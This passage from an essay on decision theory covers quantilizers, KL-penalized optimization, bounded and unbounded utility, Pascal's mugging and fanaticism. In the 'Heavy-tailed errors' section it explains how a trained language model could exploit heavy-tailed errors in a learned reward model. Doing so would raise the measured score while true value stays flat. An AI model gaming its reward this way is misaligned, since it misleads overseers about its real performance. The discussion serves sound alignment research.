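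*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent with faulty sensors. Suppose the agent must choose among 1,000 rooms with rewards from 0 to 1, where at most 10 rooms give a false reading and at least 100 show 0.9 or more. If it goes to the room with the highest reading, it may well end up in a faulty one. If it picks at random from the rooms showing 0.9 or more, the chance of picking a faulty one is at most 10%, so its expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

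A quantilizer is also unlikely to pay the mugger. Suppose the default gives a one-in-a-million chance of paying a stranger who claims magic powers. A 0.1-quantilizer then pays with a probability of at most one in 100,000. A larger promise can move paying up the ranking but cannot raise its probability above that limit.

### Where the guarantee gives out

The guarantee covers harm but not hidden benefits. The online essay *when to use quantilization* compares the rule with imitation and maximisation under different assumptions. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden losses cannot exceed some known amount, maximising may do better. If actions can have hidden effects of any size in either direction, only pure imitation still has a lower limit on performance.

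Everyday acts may well have large effects, both harmful and beneficial. Suppose the default causes 1,000 units of hidden harm and 1,000 units of hidden benefit on average, so that the two cancel. A 0.1-quantilizer could cause 10,000 units of harm and no benefit, and still satisfy the guarantee. This is a concern for anyone who thinks that ordinary choices change the far future in unforeseeable ways.

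Repeated decisions cause another problem, because the increases in risk can multiply. If a six-digit code sets off a bomb and the default presses digits at random, the default has a one-in-a-million chance of entering the code. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one digit at a time takes the top-ranked digit at every step, so it is certain to enter the code if its estimates happen to favour the right digits. Each press multiplies the risk by at most ten, so six presses can multiply it by as much as a million.

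The agent can avoid this by ranking whole six-digit sequences and drawing from the top tenth, which limits the probability of drawing the code to one in 100,000. Pruss gave similar advice about small probabilities, applying his caps to policies instead of single decisions. However, the agent must then plan far ahead, and over a long life it can depart only slightly from its default in any one decision.

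### Paying to depart from the default

A quantilizer has a sharp cut-off. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) propose a gradual alternative based on the effort of searching. If a fraction p of options would be satisfactory, a random search needs 1/p tries on average. They require that narrowing the options in two stages take as much effort as narrowing them in one, so the effort of each stage must add while the fractions multiply. The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, so the effort is −(1/α) ln p, where a larger α means that deliberation takes less effort.

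An agent that begins with default probabilities Q(x) and ends with choice probabilities P(x) then maximises

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x) × exp(αU(x)), so each action's default probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility.

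Take an agent that does A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%, with estimated utilities of 5, 6 and 10:

| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 50% |

As α increases further, the agent approaches ordinary maximisation. It can follow the rule without comparing all the options. It draws an option from its default distribution and accepts it with probability exp(α(U − U*)), where U* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. With U* = 1 and α = 10, it always accepts an option worth 1, accepts one worth 0.9 about 37% of the time, and accepts one worth 0.5 less than 1% of the time. Ortega and colleagues simulated such a search over a million options and found that each extra unit of effort added less utility than the one before. The length of the search depends on how common good options are, not on the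 total number of options.

The theory avoids the regress about how long to think by describing the agent from outside. The agent works until something interrupts it, and an observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and effort. However, someone designing an agent still has to choose α and Q.

The procedure also needs a highest possible utility, U*, for its formula. An unbounded utility function has no such maximum, and an agent that guesses one will eventually find an option that exceeds it.

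The penalty protects Pascal much less than a quantilizer does, because it grows only with the logarithm of an action's rarity, and the mugger can easily promise enough to outweigh it. If paying the mugger has a default probability of one in a million and α is 1, an advantage of 20 units makes Pascal pay 99.8% of the time. Bostrom's mugger offered an expected return of a hundred wallets, so Pascal hands over his wallet almost every time.

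### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty. They train a model to write text that scores well on a learned measure of human approval, and penalise it for departing from an earlier version of itself. They hope the score is accurate for text like the earlier version's, so that staying close to that version keeps the errors small. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the earlier version was equally likely to produce either of two outputs, only the measured score separates them, so training favours the worse one whenever it scores higher.

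In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat an action's measured utility as its true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, an agent can make its expected measured utility as high as it likes with almost no penalty, while its true utility is no better than the default's.

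For example, let the default produce a measured utility above t with probability 1/t^1.5, and suppose that extreme scores are nearly always errors. The agent raises the probability of exceeding t to 100/t and otherwise behaves as before:

| t | Default probability | New probability | Gain in measured utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | at least about 100 | about 0.001 |
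| 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | at least about 100 | about 0.000000002 |

In the first row, the agent behaves normally 9,999 times in 10,000. In the remaining case, it takes an action that the default would almost never take, because that action's score is greatly inflated. If that action were also harmful, the expected harm from it would be 100,000 times what the default causes. With a 0.1-quantilizer, it would be at most ten times what the default causes.

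A stricter satisficer runs into the same trouble. Suppose the true values of options follow a standard bell curve and the estimates are exact, except that one option in a thousand has a score 1,000 too high. The agent picks at random from the options that meet its standard:

| Standard | Average true value of accepted options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.0015 |

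Being choosier helps up to a standard of 2. Beyond 3, the options that pass are more often errors than good options, and at 5 the agent does no better than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for errors that are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines how badly Goodhart's law applies.

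The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Under these conditions, an agent that gradually relaxes the penalty can reach arbitrarily high true utility, if true utility has no upper limit. Independence is essential. Kwa and colleagues describe a case without it, where the scores are exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. If the noise is large enough, nearly every option with an extreme score is mediocre.

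Whether actual errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues used small and medium-sized models of human approval to score 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about errors that occur once in a billion. Even where errors are heavy-tailed, the theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and an agent may not find them, depending on how it learns.

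Later work has looked for a better penalty. In simulations, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found that with heavy-tailed scores and a KL penalty, true reward first rose with measured reward and then fell. Higher-order Rényi divergences, which more heavily penalize making a rare action much more common, gave a steadier relationship. The order needed depends on how heavy the tail is. In the example with 1/t^1.5, any order below 3 would fail in the same way as KL divergence. At infinite order, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio of new to default probability, which a quantilizer limits to 1/q. A different remedy, in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), is to lower a score where it is uncertain, a softened worst-case rule.

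### What the default has to supply

Each of these procedures relies somewhat less on the agent's estimates and more on another assumption. Kelly betting assumes that not betting is safe. A satisficer depends on which options it meets first, so someone who controls their order can control its choice. A quantilizer needs a default with low expected harm. The KL penalty also needs scores to become rare quickly enough under the default as they get higher.

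Human behaviour is usually proposed as the default, but this works only if it can be described at the right level of detail. A perfect prediction of one person's next action may give a single action nearly all the probability, leaving the agent nothing to choose from. A looser description includes more good ideas and more dangerous ones.

Ordinary behaviour also includes little that suits an extraordinary situation. If an asteroid is approaching and the default gives a one-in-a-million chance of launching the only missile that could stop it, a 0.1-quantilizer launches with a probability of at most one in 100,000. This is the same limit that protected Pascal's wallet, and the agent cannot raise it, even for good reasons, without trusting the estimates that the limit was meant to guard against.

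## The case for a bounded utility function and its costs

A quantilizer limits an agent's mistakes by keeping it close to its ordinary behaviour, which is a handicap in an emergency that calls for unusual action, such as an approaching asteroid. A bounded utility function limits mistakes by capping how much utility any promise or threat can involve. Several authors have argued that rational agents must have bounded utility functions anyway, in which case an agent would get this protection without giving anything up. Their proofs all involve something infinite, and each depends on an assumption that a defender of unbounded utility can reject.

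### Savage's seventh axiom

An agent that satisfies Leonard Savage's first six axioms maximises expected utility among acts with finitely many possible outcomes, and its utility function can be unbounded. His seventh axiom, P7, extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes. If the agent considers one act at least as good as every possible outcome of a second act, P7 requires it to consider the first act at least as good as the second. Likewise, if it considers every possible outcome of the second act at least as good as the first act, it must consider the second act at least as good as the first.

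Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that the seven axioms together imply that utility is bounded. A St Petersburg game that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility illustrates why.

1. A version of the game that never pays more than 2ⁿ is worth n + 1 units. The full game is at least as good, so it is better than a sure n units, whatever n is. It is therefore better than every prize it can pay.
2. A second game pays 3 units instead of 2 if the first toss is heads, and is otherwise the same. This game is clearly better than the original.
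3. Every prize in the second game is finite, so the original game is better than each of them. By P7, the original is at least as good as the second game, which contradicts step 2.

The contradiction cannot arise if utility has a maximum, because the prizes then cannot keep doubling in utility. The proof assumes P7 and that the agent can rank every imaginable assignment of outcomes to states, including this one. An agent could keep the first six axioms and drop P7, but would then have no theory for acts with infinitely many outcomes.

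Kosonen notes that the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern also require utility to be bounded once they cover prospects like the St Petersburg game. Continuity requires some gamble between the St Petersburg game and nothing to be exactly as good as a sure ten units. But for an agent with unbounded utility, any chance of playing the game, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, is better than ten units.

### McGee's series of bets

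The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that an agent with unbounded utility can lose for certain by accepting bets that it finds attractive one at a time. Decision theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell it with a gambler who will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. He offers these bets, each of which is void in all other cases:

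| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the coin never lands tails | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 9 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on toss 2 | 21 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if it is on toss 3 | 45 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The series continues forever, with each new loss twice the last plus 2 and each new win twice the last plus 3. Every bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to 2. Yet an agent that accepts every bet loses exactly 1 unit. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, the agent wins 21 on bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4.

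An agent whose utility cannot exceed 1,000 would stop betting in time. Bet 9 should pay 1,533 but can pay at most 1,000, and the agent is twice as likely to lose 766 as to win. The bet's expected utility is therefore about −1, so the agent declines it.

Yudkowsky's essay *Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument assumes little about utility. Utility need not be proportional to money or lives, and no outcome has to be infinitely good, as long as there is always a better one. A reader of *Trust in Bayes* attributes the problem to the arithmetic, since the expected gains of the separate bets add up to 2 while the expected gain of the whole set is −1. A comment under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay defending bounded utility, compares this to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − … Pairing the terms from the start gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, while pairing them from the second term gives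 −1 − 1 − 1 − … Mathematicians conclude from such cases that some series have no sum, not that there is a largest number.

Arntzenius and his co-authors deny that an infinite Dutch book shows any irrationality, and call a ban on unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat". They also describe an infinite Dutch book that bounding utility does not prevent. God picks one of infinitely many planets, and the Archangel Gabriel considers all of them equally likely, so his credence in each is smaller than any positive fraction. For each planet n, Satan offers Gabriel a bet that costs him $2 if God picks that planet and otherwise pays him $1/2ⁿ. Each bet looks favourable, but if Gabriel accepts them all, he loses $2 on one and wins less than $1 in total on the rest.

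No more than a few dollars are ever at stake, so bounding utility makes no difference. Gabriel's mistake, if he makes one, is to spread his credence evenly over infinitely many planets. Savage's axioms permit this, so an agent could satisfy all seven axioms, have a bounded utility function and still lose to Satan. If infinite Dutch books are evidence of irrationality, a bounded utility function is not enough to prevent that irrationality.

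### Trouble within a single gamble

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a set of impossibility results in 2022 that do not need a series of bets. A single game can show the basic conflict. Its prizes triple, so that it pays 3 units with probability 1/2, 9 with probability 1/4, 27 with probability 1/8 and so on. The agent would prefer an even chance of 9 to a sure 3, an even chance of 27 to a sure 9, and likewise for every later prize. Now replace each prize with an even chance of the next one:

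| Prize | 0 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Probability after | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The new game replaces every prize with something better, so it should be better than the old one. But the only difference between the games is that an even chance of winning 3 has become an even chance of winning nothing, so the new game is worse. An agent with unbounded utility therefore has to give up the principle that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, though it can keep the principle for gambles with finitely many parts.

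Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs showed in *Infinite Prospects* (2021) that an agent with unbounded utility can be willing to pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game and can swap it for a ticket to another, independent game for a fee of one unit. The games are alike, so the agent should decline. But if it first learns what its ticket has won, it will want to pay for the swap whatever the prize is, because a new game is better than any finite prize. Since it can foresee this, it should be willing to pay something not to find out. Russell and Isaacs argue that the problem arises because the game is better than any outcome the agent could have, so no outcome is exactly as good as the game. They do not object to infinite utility as such.

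Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that expected utility is undefined for an agent that has a computable, unbounded utility function and gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express, as in Solomonoff induction. As in Pascal's mugging, the utility of the outcomes can grow faster than their probability shrinks. A program can specify the number n in at most about 2 log₂ n bits, so the hypothesis that an act leads to an outcome worth 2ⁿ has a probability of at least c/n², where c is a small constant. The hypothesis therefore contributes at least c × 2ⁿ/n² to the expected utility. This is about 10²⁶ × c when n is 100 and about 10⁵⁵ × c when n is 200, and it keeps growing with n, so the sum does not converge.

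De Blanc assumes that the probabilities of hypotheses do not fall faster than every computable function. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives an example that breaks this assumption. In the example, each planet in the universe is worth one unit, and the chance that there are exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Utility is unbounded, but its expected value is 2. The reply under the essay is that this needs a strange prior that penalises large things. An agent with that prior would have been almost certain that the universe held fewer than a hundred planets, but astronomers have already found thousands.

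### What this means for an agent with finitely many bets

McGee conceded that nobody can make infinitely many bets, so people with a purely practical interest in decision theory need not worry about his example. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes him as saying he cared because he wanted a standard of rationality that one could rely on even when facing infinitely many choices. He thought it would be surprising if choosing rationally depended on having only finitely many choices to make.

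If the series of bets is finite, the loss is no longer certain, because no later loss cancels a win on the last bet. An agent that accepts only the first twenty bets loses 1 unit with a probability of 99.9998%, but it has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 3,145,725. Its expected gain is just under 2, which is the sum of the expected gains from the separate bets, so there is no inconsistency. The agent must still decide whether to accept a near-certain loss for a tiny chance of a huge gain, but Pascal's mugging already raises that question, so McGee's argument adds little for a real agent.

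The arguments about single gambles come closer to real decisions, because an agent needs only one choice to face a prospect with infinitely many outcomes. If the agent considers only a finite list of outcomes, the list has a best and a worst item, so expected utility exists and the contradictions disappear. But the answer may then depend on where the list stops. The game with tripling prizes is worth about 170 units if the agent considers the first ten prizes and about 10,000 if it considers twenty. De Blanc's theorem therefore matters even to agents that never add up an infinite series, because it implies that considering more far-fetched outcomes need not bring their estimates closer to a settled value.

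### Fifty thousand trades

A bound removes these problems but has drawbacks in ordinary finite gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. It fails, and she dies that night.

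Each trade looks good, but the whole series looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of three faults:

- It is reckless: for any sure good, however large, and any positive probability, however small, there is some greater good that is worth taking at that probability instead.
- It is timid: in some cases, no increase in the size of a good can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
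- It is intransitive: it ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A above C.

If a ranking is not timid, a large enough prize always makes a slight fall in probability worthwhile. A finite number of these falls can reduce the probability from certainty to any positive value, however small. If the ranking is also transitive, the last prospect must rank above the first, so the ranking is reckless.

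Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity. An agent that prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, would pay to trade the last for the first, and could then repeat the whole series of trades.

An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper limit and reckless otherwise. The agent that values n happy years at n/(n + 100) accepts five trades, which leave it with a ticket that has a 99.5% chance of giving it 100,000 years. It then declines a 99.4% chance of a million years, and would decline any number of years at that probability, which seems sensible in the deathbed case.

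It looks less sensible in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2020, working paper) describe two prospects that depend on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. For the agent with utility function n/(n + 100), the extra years add less than 10⁻⁸ of utility. If an hour of misery is as bad as a happy hour is good, the extra hour of misery lowers utility by about 10⁻⁶. The agent therefore turns down an even chance of a happy life 10⁷⁰ times as long to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery.

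A similar problem arises with saving lives. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A second version saves 10,000 people in 99% of winning cases and 999 in the rest. A third saves 100,000 in 99% of winning cases and 998 in the rest. Each step multiplies the larger number by ten and, at worst, saves one fewer person, so each seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent may have to rank this raffle no higher than the original, in which case it must reject at least one of the steps.

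An agent can count every life equally and still have a bounded utility function if it dislikes risk, so that its utility levels off while the value of lives does not. But its caution has to be extreme enough to produce the same choices as valuing each additional life less. Risk-weighted expected utility theory instead gives bad outcomes extra weight by transforming the probabilities, but this is not enough to prevent recklessness. If the transformation squares every probability, for example, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in 10¹², and a mugger only has to multiply the payoff he promises by another million.

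Recklessness causes problems even for agents that do not maximise expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas build a generalised St Petersburg game that a reckless agent must prefer to every one of the game's possible outcomes, much as in the argument from P7. Such an agent will also prefer any positive chance of an infinite good to any finite good. It will give up on a finite long shot if evidence lowers the probability far enough, but it will pursue an infinite good until the probability is exactly zero.

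### Counting good lives in ancient Egypt

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a donor who can either spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life or fund research with a minute chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research seems absurd, but argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

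Wilkinson's case rests mainly on what an agent must accept to avoid fanaticism. One consequence is that its choices can change when all the values at stake grow in proportion. The agent with utility function n/(n + 100) prefers a 90% chance of two happy years to one year for certain. If both amounts are a thousand times larger, it prefers the sure 1,000 years to a 90% chance of 2,000. Wilkinson objects to this when the quantity is moral value itself, since each unit of that is worth as much as any other. He has no objection when the quantity is money or apples, which can become less useful as they accumulate.

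The next cost is that the agent's choices can depend on facts it cannot affect. Suppose its utility is N/(N + 100), where N is the number of good lives in all of history, in millions. It can add 10 million good lives for certain or take a 5% chance of adding a billion. If the past contained no good lives, the sure option adds twice as much expected utility as the gamble. If the past contained ten billion, the gamble adds more than four times as much as the sure option. The gamble becomes the better choice once the past contains more than about 138 million good lives, so the agent may need to estimate how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt before it can decide.

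One family of functions partly escapes this objection. With a utility of 1 − e^(−N/100), a known number of past lives shrinks all the differences between the options by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But this function has a ceiling and no floor. If bad lives outnumbered good ones by a billion (N = −1,000), utility would be about −22,000, and it would fall faster as N decreased further. The agent would therefore still be exposed to threats of enormous harm, though it would be protected from promises of enormous benefit. If N can take any value, no function with both a floor and a ceiling keeps its rankings when the past changes.

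Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument that applies to every timid agent. Suppose another galaxy will contain n lives with probability p, whatever the agent does. One option creates a trillion times n lives here, but only if the other galaxy contains n lives. The other option creates just n lives here, only if the other galaxy is empty, and with a probability less than a trillionth of p. For some n and p, a timid agent does not prefer the first option, although it creates a trillion times as many lives with more than a trillion times the probability.

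Uncertainty about the past can lead an agent to take the long shots it wanted to avoid. Wilkinson compares a sure gain v with a probability ε of an enormous gain. If the agent's uncertainty about the value of everything else has a sufficiently heavy tail and a typical spread of at least v/ε, the gamble gives it a better chance than the sure gain of exceeding *every* level of total value. An agent whose utility rises with total value must then take the gamble, even if its utility is bounded. For a sure gain of one life and a one-in-a-billion chance, the spread would have to be about a billion lives. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that people should be at least that uncertain if they know how little astronomers can say about life elsewhere.

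Some opponents of fanaticism try to ignore what happened in the past. Wilkinson replies that they would then take the gamble while uncertain about, say, the ancient Indus Valley, even though they know they would reject it after learning the facts, whatever the facts were. An agent that maximises bounded expected utility avoids this inconsistency because it averages over everything it might learn. The drawback is that facts about the past affect its choice.

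But fanatics can also foresee their own changes of mind. The holder of the St Petersburg ticket knows that it will want to swap, whatever it learns about its prize. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) discusses both Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument and the argument about distant galaxies. Kosonen sets out a proof that fanaticism is false if we accept both a general principle against such foreseeable changes of mind and the principle that better chances of better outcomes are better. Wilkinson therefore needs a narrower principle that counts against those who reject fanaticism, such as the bounded agent, but not against fanatics.

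The Egyptian objection is weaker when the utility function covers only the agent's own life. She can easily take her past into account, and it is not strange for her to care less about another year after a thousand happy ones. It is much stranger for a donor to care less about a sick child because other people had good lives 4,000 years ago.

### Worse for every villager

Kosonen's thesis identifies another drawback of bounded utility functions, for agents that care about other people. She shows that if an agent treats total value as the sum of everyone's wellbeing but applies a bounded utility function to that total, it will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

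For example, suppose a village of 1,000 people faces two plans. Under one, a coin toss decides whether everyone dies or everyone lives. Under the other, a fair lottery picks 499 people to die. Each villager has a 50% chance of dying under the first plan and a 49.9% chance under the second, so each would choose the lottery. An agent that assigns N deaths a utility of −N/(N + 100) values the coin toss at about −0.45 and the lottery at about −0.83, so it chooses the coin toss.

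The agent prefers a gamble with everyone's life because the first few hundred deaths already account for most of the utility it can lose. Beckstead and Thomas find the same pattern with suffering. If a year of suffering for ten billion people already takes the agent close to its floor, it will accept a 50% chance of extending that suffering to 10⁸⁰ people in return for a 50% chance of giving one person a second enjoyable day. A floor on utility keeps an agent from paying Yudkowsky's mugger, but it also makes the agent care too little about enlarging a disaster that is already bad.

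Unbounded theories do not escape every conflict of this kind. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) show that two principles conflict when there may be infinitely many people. One is that an option that is better for everyone is better overall, and the other is that an option that is sure to turn out better is better. The conflict affects many theories besides utilitarianism and expected value. The village, however, has only 1,000 people, and an agent that added up expected deaths would choose the lottery.

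### Where to put the ceiling

A bound also has to be in the right place. Suppose Pascal values his wallet at one unit and a happy day at one unit, and his utility rises steadily with the number of happy days until it reaches a ceiling. He refuses every mugger only if his credence that the mugger is honest, multiplied by the ceiling, comes to no more than the one unit he would give up. The last column counts 80-year lives in which every day is happy:

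| Credence that the mugger is honest | Highest safe ceiling, in happy days | The same ceiling in lives |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 million | 34 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 34,000 |
| One in a trillion | 1 trillion | 34 million |
| One in a quadrillion | 1 quadrillion | 34 billion |

A ceiling of 34 billion lives, about four times the world's population, is high enough to cover most of what people care about now. But it protects Pascal only if he never gives a mugger's claim a probability above one in a quadrillion, and his estimates could easily be a thousand times too high. To be safe against that error, he must lower the ceiling to 34 million lives, and then he values saving the population of a large country as much as saving everyone on Earth. A utility function that levels off gradually would make this loss less abrupt, but at some point it would still have to ignore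 most of the difference between saving more lives and saving fewer.

Kosonen also notes that an agent with a bounded utility function will pay the mugger if the bound is high enough. One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asked how anyone would find the bound, since a low one looks like insensitivity to scale and a very high one makes no practical difference. The essay's author put the bound very high, above his hopes for humanity but not wildly above them, and acknowledged that he was not offering practical advice.

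He thought his utility function had a bound because, when he imagined a perfect world and tried to improve it, the improvements seemed to approach a limit. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips in the universe would never have that experience, because there could always be another paper clip. A commenter wondered whether the limit merely reflects the way people get used to pleasures. Introspection is also a poor guide to numbers like 34 billion, and an agent that chooses a bound only because it would resist muggers is no longer finding out what it values.

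Uncertainty about whether utility should be bounded can undo the effect of a bound. Suppose Pascal is 99.9% sure that his utility should stop at a billion happy days, and gives a 0.1% chance to the view that it should have no limit. If he averages over the two views, as many philosophers recommend, the unlimited view still contributes a thousandth of whatever the mugger promises. The mugger can make up for that by multiplying his offer by a thousand, and Pascal will hand over his wallet. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under this approach, any credence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless.

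## Whether an unbounded utility function can survive in a workable procedure

Given the costs of a bounded utility function, could an agent leave its utility function unbounded and still follow a safe procedure?

### What could survive

"Unbounded utility" can refer to three different things. An agent has unbounded values if it places no limit on how good an outcome can be. It has unbounded expectations if it multiplies those same values by probabilities to compare prospects. It is a fanatic if it would give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.

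An agent can have unbounded values without being a fanatic. Suppose it values every happy year equally, so that 10¹⁰⁰ years are ten times as good as 10⁹⁹, but compares prospects by averaging n/(n + 100) instead of n, the number of years. Between sure outcomes, it always chooses more years. But it will not give up a sure hundred years, which score 0.5 on this bounded scale, for any prize with a probability below one half. Agents that rank prospects by their medians, or that cap improbable results, also keep their unbounded values.

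Fanaticism is harder to avoid when utility is unbounded. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure good worth U and a gamble that gives a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing. The agent will prefer the gamble if the prize is worth more than U/p, and with unbounded utility some possible prize always is, however small p is. To avoid this, the agent must have some reason to think that vast prizes never come with a probability of p. Limiting the stake, as a Kelly gambler whose logarithmic utility is unbounded does, helps only when the agent can choose its stake.

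Refusing long shots in general is harder than refusing Pascal's mugger. Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that most real decisions shift a little probability between two outcomes that are both already likely. For example, a voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, and her vote would raise that chance very slightly.

Bounding utility may even make an agent more willing to pursue such shifts. Let utility be N/(|N| + 100), where N is the number of good lives minus the number of bad ones, in millions. Suppose the future will contain either a trillion good lives or a trillion bad ones. The agent can either add ten million good lives whatever happens or move some probability from the bad future to the good one. An agent whose utility was simply N would give up the ten million lives only for a shift of at least 5 in a million. The bounded agent would give them up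 for a shift of 5 in ten billion, because both futures are so close to the limits of its utility function that ten million more lives hardly change its utility.

Tarsney proves that an agent cannot avoid fanaticism in all such cases if its preferences form no cycles, it holds that any outcome could be better or worse, and it accepts a very weak dominance principle. He recommends a middle position, on which an agent may leave some long shots unranked against sure gains.

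### Ranking fewer acts

The proof that Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded requires the agent to rank every imaginable assignment of outcomes to states. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, drops that requirement and keeps Savage's other postulates. The agent still ranks all acts with finitely many outcomes. It ranks an act with infinitely many outcomes only if the act meets two further conditions:

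- Some act with finitely many outcomes is exactly as good.
- If the act is better than some act with finitely many outcomes, it remains better after the agent caps its best results at some high enough level. Likewise, if it is worse, it remains worse after the agent raises its worst results to some low enough level.

Wakker calls the second condition truncation-continuity. A coin game that pays 1.5ⁿ units if the first heads comes on toss n has an expected utility of ¾ + (¾)² + (¾)³ + … = 3. Under this condition, an agent that prefers the game to a sure 2.9 units must also prefer some capped version of it to the sure 2.9. With prizes capped at the eleventh, about 86 units, the game is still worth 2.92.

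The St Petersburg game fails the first condition. Suppose it were exactly as good as an act worth 20 units. A version capped at 2²⁰ is worth 21, so it would be better than the full game even though it never pays more. The agent therefore leaves the game unranked. It ranks only acts with finite expected utility, and among these it maximises expected utility.

Wakker regards completeness as the most questionable condition in decision theory, and many people would agree that an agent need not rank every act that mathematics can describe. A commenter on the online essay *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* similarly objects that Savage's axioms cover physically impossible acts. The essay's author replies that we could be wrong about physics, so "impossible" usually means very improbable. If an agent did not rank such acts, Wakker's theorem would give it no guidance when someone offered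 it the St Petersburg game.

The theorem gives even less protection against Pascal's mugger. The mugger's offer has only two outcomes, so Wakker's agent must rank it, and the agent will pay if the promised reward is large enough. Wakker's extension allows unbounded expected utilities without contradiction, but the agent is still fanatical.

### Probabilities that fall as promises grow

An agent could instead keep its utility function and change its probabilities. Suppose Pascal thinks a promise of one day of bliss has a one-in-a-million chance of being kept. If the probability of getting x days falls in proportion to 1/√x, a promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth 1,000 days. If it falls in proportion to 1/x, every promise is worth a millionth of a day. If it falls in proportion to 1/x², larger promises are worth less than smaller ones.

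*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* prefers a probability that falls in exact proportion to the size of the promised payout over one that falls faster. If it fell faster, an agent might accept 2,000 offers at a penny each but reject the same deal for $20. This objection is weak, because 2,000 kept promises add up to one large payout, and the agent should judge them together.

It is harder to say why the probability should fall at any particular rate. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who gives a promise of x days the probability

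1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

No promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. But the mugger introduces his boss, who claims that whenever the mugger would promise x days, 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. Even if Pascal thinks a promise of x + 1 days is only half as likely as a promise of x days, his expected reward is now infinite. It stays infinite even if he gives the boss's story a chance of only one in 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal escapes by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula, but when the mugger asks why, he can give no reason except that he wants to keep his wallet.

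### The leverage penalty

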